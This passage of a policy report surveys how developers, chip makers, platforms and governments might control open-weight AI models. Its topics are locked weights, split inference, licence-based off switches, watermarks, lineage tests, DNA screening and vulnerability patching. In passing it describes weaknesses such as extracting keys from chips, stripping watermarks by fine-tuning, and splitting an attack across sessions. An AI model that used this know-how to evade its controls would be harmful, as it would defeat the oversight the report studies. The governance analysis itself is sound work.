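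Tying weights to chips suits a customer whom the developer only partly trusts, because the filters stay in place offline. But the customer has the chip and can spend as long as it likes attacking it. In discussing location checks, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it unclear whether current chips could resist physical attacks to extract their private keys. If one attack succeeds, the attacker has readable weights that run on any suitable machine. A developer also can't lock weights it has already published, because anyone with a copy already has them in readable form.

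### Keeping part of the model on a server

In split inference, a developer keeps some of the model's layers on its server and the user's device runs the rest. For every token, the device sends intermediate results to the server and waits for the reply. The developer can patch the layers on its server, refuse to serve a user or end the service. It can also observe something of how people use the model, because the intermediate results may reveal parts of the text. This gives users less privacy than they may expect.

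Split inference gives the developer nearly as much control as it has over a hosted model, but it needs nearly as good a connection. If each exchange with the server takes 0.1 seconds, a 300-token answer requires 30 seconds of waiting. Over a satellite link with a delay of 0.6 seconds, the wait is three minutes, and without a connection the model can't answer. Split inference may suit a phone that is usually online, but not an air-gapped site. A determined user might also record many exchanges and use them to train substitutes for the missing layers, which is easier if the server holds only a few layers.

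Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle, a device could run a model while the weights stay encrypted. The answer is encrypted too, however, and decrypting it requires the key. The device must therefore either connect to the developer for every answer or store the key itself, in which case the developer again depends on a chip to hide the key from the device's owner.

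The calculations are also extremely slow, and the method has so far been practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while even the smaller version of Gemini Nano has 1.8 billion. Most research on encrypted inference has the opposite aim. It tries to hide a user's data from the server that runs the model, which would prevent the developer from monitoring requests.

### Proposals for chips that enforce rules

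Some researchers want to build such controls into the chips that run the largest models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general design commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and check that the chip's work follows agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways to build it, from redesigned chips to retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software. The design had unsolved technical problems in 2025. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a narrower mechanism, in which a chip needs a regular supply of licences to keep working.

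The US Congress is considering a much weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to help the government find out whether advanced AI chips have been smuggled. The options in the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) are on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that it can account for its chips, not a chip's signed proof of its software.

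An earlier version of the Chip Security Act would have had officials study mechanisms that slow a chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. Under the June 2026 text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the bill cannot be read as an instruction to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to chips for location checks. The text also excludes chips inside the United States and chips not meant for AI data centres, so it does not cover most phones, cars and robots.

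On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on chip exports (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott agreed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, and that his was the last approval needed. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, so its limits may differ from those in the June text.

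If the bill passes, it could take years to have an effect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's March version gave the Commerce Department a year to require the first mechanisms, and that stronger ones might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that operators who knew when a "periodic" inspection was coming could hide chips beforehand.

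The most debated option is to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and can't show who is using a chip. An air-gapped chip can't reply to the servers, so its owner would have to rely on audits or formal statements.

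Companies and lawmakers disagree about whether chip makers could do even this. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

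Nvidia has since taken a partial step on its own. On 30 November it said that companies outside the US that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying a chip's identity and location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News adds that the tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and that a well-resourced adversary could fake a location.

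Location checks do not let anyone stop a model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports them, stresses that a chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. The checks could still help the authorities find a large, unlicensed data centre, but a smuggled chip would run an open-weight model as well as a legal chip would.

### Who should be able to switch a model off

Whoever signs the licences decides whether the model runs. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives this role to the company that provides the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large AI projects. Both proposals are for data centres, where a wrongful shutdown mostly costs money. Wrongly shutting down an ambulance service's devices could kill people, and a foreign government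 might have the power to do it. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips, and a remote off switch would give foreign buyers more reason for distrust than a location check would.

Dividing the signing key among several parties makes abuse and theft harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum, in which a minimum number of independent holders must cooperate to issue a licence. Suppose any three of five holders are enough, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen. The chance that thieves get at least three keys is about 0.1 per cent. If each holder also has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency, at least three will be available 99 per cent of the time. If all five had to sign, a renewal would be possible only 59 per cent of the time.

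A quorum also makes a model harder to withdraw, because its licences lapse only if three of the five holders refuse to renew them. This protects a hospital against one hostile holder, but a developer that has found a serious fault must persuade other holders to refuse too.

For a medical or rescue system, the operator should be able to stop the model immediately, since its staff can see what is happening and start the fallback. The developer can have a slower way to stop it, by refusing to renew its licence. If a 30-day licence is renewed every week, a hospital has at least 23 days to find a replacement or challenge the decision. The US government's order of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models out of use for less time than that. A government that considered a model dangerous might not accept a delay of 23 days or more, so the licence period needs to be agreed with regulators before the hospital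 depends on the model.

Licences can also lapse when nobody wants them to. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working for good, and it recommends encrypted backups in several places. A locked model could also stop working for good if its developer went bankrupt. An operator can guard against this by having an independent party hold a final, long-lasting licence and release it only if the developer stops trading.

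## Tracing copies and strengthening defences outside the model

Licences and locked chips protect only models whose weights have stayed private. Once a model's weights are public, researchers can still trace some copies. DNA suppliers, software maintainers and banks can also make attacks harder, whatever model the attacker uses.

### Watermarks and family resemblance

A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a model or its output. In the simplest kind, the software that runs the model slightly favours certain words, and a detector designed for that pattern can recognise it in a long enough text. Anyone with a private copy of the model can avoid this watermark by running the model with other software. To make a watermark that is copied along with the weights, a developer can train the model to answer a secret phrase in an odd way, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. An investigator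 can use the secret phrase to recognise the model through an ordinary chat window, even if a company sells access to it under another name.

Many watermarks don't survive normal use. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks for tracing a model's output could become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning, which people routinely do to open models. Some watermarks in the weights are more durable, but they can still fail if someone trains a new model to imitate the marked model's answers. Developers also seem to make little use of watermarks. Casper's team read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and six image and video models, and found no mention of any method of tracing copies, though a developer may use one without saying so.

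Investigators can also trace a model that carries no mark. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a variant still resembles the model it came from. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from weights alone, and statistical tests can show whether two models come from separate training runs. If police found a model on a suspect's computer, such a test could identify the original. They could then look up its published safety tests and known weaknesses.

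Comparing two models takes little compute, but Hugging Face had more than two million public models in October 2025, and people may upload thousands more each day. A test that wrongly reported a match once in 1,000 comparisons would falsely link about 2,100 of the public models to any given original. Current methods are also less reliable when a model combines several parents, when it was trained to imitate another model, or when someone has deliberately hidden its origin.

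All these methods need either the model's file or its answers. Someone who downloads a model, retrains it and runs it at home provides neither, unless they later publish its answers.

### How use restrictions fade

Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. When someone modifies the model and uploads the result, the abilities carry over automatically, but the restrictions stay visible only if the uploader restates them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often uploaders do so.

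They collected the public details of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and a variant of it. They then traced 133,812 descendants of the 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use, going up to ten generations down. A program checked each licence for restrictions. In a comparison with human judgements, 96 per cent of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91 per cent of those that existed.

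The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations, so three generations cut it to about a fifth. Public information was enough to judge a model's restrictions for 38 per cent of models after one generation, for more than half at some points over the next three, and for only 9 per cent after seven. Xu and colleagues call the seventh generation the "governance horizon", because at least 80 per cent of the models beyond it lack enough public information to judge their restrictions.

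Restrictions don't have to fade this way. The team ran a similar check on PyPI, a library of software packages that list their dependencies in machine-readable form. Licence strictness there, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 1 to 0.42 in two steps and then mostly levelled off.

Platforms could copy some of this. In simulations, requiring variants to inherit their parents' restrictions had no effect until the platform enforced the rule on at least half of the models with missing licences, because many of those models have no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with "restricted" as the default when there is nothing to inherit, worked better. It extended the horizon from 7 generations to 8.5 on average at 50 per cent enforcement, and to about 20 at 75 per cent.

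The study covers one platform on one date, and it measures whether restrictions are visible, not whether people obey them. A restriction may be legally binding even if the model's page omits it. Better records would help companies that want to comply and help regulators find out whom to ask, but they wouldn't stop a fraudster.

### What platforms and hosting companies can do

A download platform can delete a model's page, suspend the uploader, or require identification before a download, but it first has to find the model. Casper and colleagues note that platforms struggle to do this reliably. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards appeared after its release. Deleting a page makes a variant harder for casual users to find, but anyone who has a copy can upload it again under another name or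 to another site.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models legally responsible for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm. That would give large platforms a reason to check more carefully what they host. But the paper also warns that closing access alone moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Strict removal could have the same effect if uploaders moved to sites that nobody checks.

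The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that developers can also infer how people use downloaded models from abuse of comparable hosted ones. For example, if a hosting company catches customers using an open-weight model to imitate a bank's website, people with private copies are probably doing the same, and the bank can prepare. Abuse of hosted models shows what kinds of misuse to expect but not how common they are, since careful criminals avoid hosted models.

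### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

If most misuse of private copies goes unseen, defenders have to stop it outside the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They say that whether a request is harmful depends on its context, which an attacker can hide from the model. For example, a phishing email may tell someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The email is harmless by itself because the danger is in the attachment. The model never sees the attachment, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

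They apply the same reasoning to biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and to disinformation, where an attacker can ask for accurate summaries and add the misleading part later. Defences should therefore be placed where the attacker uses the output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous links.

Parts of this argument are weaker now. Agents can carry out much of an attack themselves, so a model that writes a phishing email may also build the fake website, which gives it enough context to detect the purpose of both. An attacker can still divide the work between separate sessions, however. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, a position that is hard to maintain after GLM-5.3's results. But more capable open models make defences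 outside the model more necessary.

They also accept that hosting has an advantage, because judging an account's whole history is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. They want everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence usually needs synthetic DNA, so suppliers can check orders without knowing whether AI was involved. In the United States this was voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the government published a policy for researchers with federal funding. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which also reports experts'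 objections:

- Suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them.
- The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, or benchtop machines already in use.
- People can also alter DNA without having to synthesise it from scratch, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out.

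Congress could extend the rules to all buyers. The legal text for this already exists, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy applies only in the United States, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

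*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and 90 per cent of those caught a given order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would still succeed 28 per cent of the time. The other attempts would alert a supplier, which could tell the police. An attacker would therefore want to know which suppliers are careless, and one of the targets is to keep attackers uncertain about this.

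AI can also weaken the screening, because biological design tools can help someone disguise a dangerous sequence. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an early Google DeepMind method for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The watermark could reassure suppliers about designs that carry it, but someone with an open design tool could leave it out.

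### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can also repair software before attackers exploit it, which is the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The company publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table shows the figures from Anthropic (2026) for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
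| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's code | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, when Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but by either count, far more flaws have been found than fixed.

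Commercial software may be doing better. Partner companies' repairs to their own products don't appear in the ledger, and Anthropic reported in an early update on Glasswing that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers, and bad reports waste their time. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

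AI could also write the repairs, but it did so poorly in one test. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved. Six hard cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

A fix also protects nobody until people install it. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Faster installation may therefore do more good than finding another thousand flaws. So far, the backlog has not led to many known attacks. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. This count excludes flaws still waiting for a public record.

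### Harms that leave no later point to intervene

Some checks stop harm at the last step. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A bank could also hold large payments to new recipients until it has called the customer on a known number. Either check works whether the fraudster used a hosted model, a private copy or no AI.

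Society pays for most such defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and think developers should bear some of the cost because they profit from the models. However, they know of no legal tool that would make developers pay.

The more basic objection is that some harms have no later step at which outside defences could stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful as soon as it exists. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. No bank or supplier is involved who could block it, and if the user keeps the images on a private machine, the police may never learn of them. The only protection may be for the developer to remove the model's ability to make this material before releasing it.

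Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. An example from biology supports this view. An attacker who already owns a benchtop DNA synthesiser doesn't need to order DNA, so screening orders would miss them, and the next check may be weak. Atanda (2026) reports in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. A model that never learned the dangerous details might still slow that attacker down.
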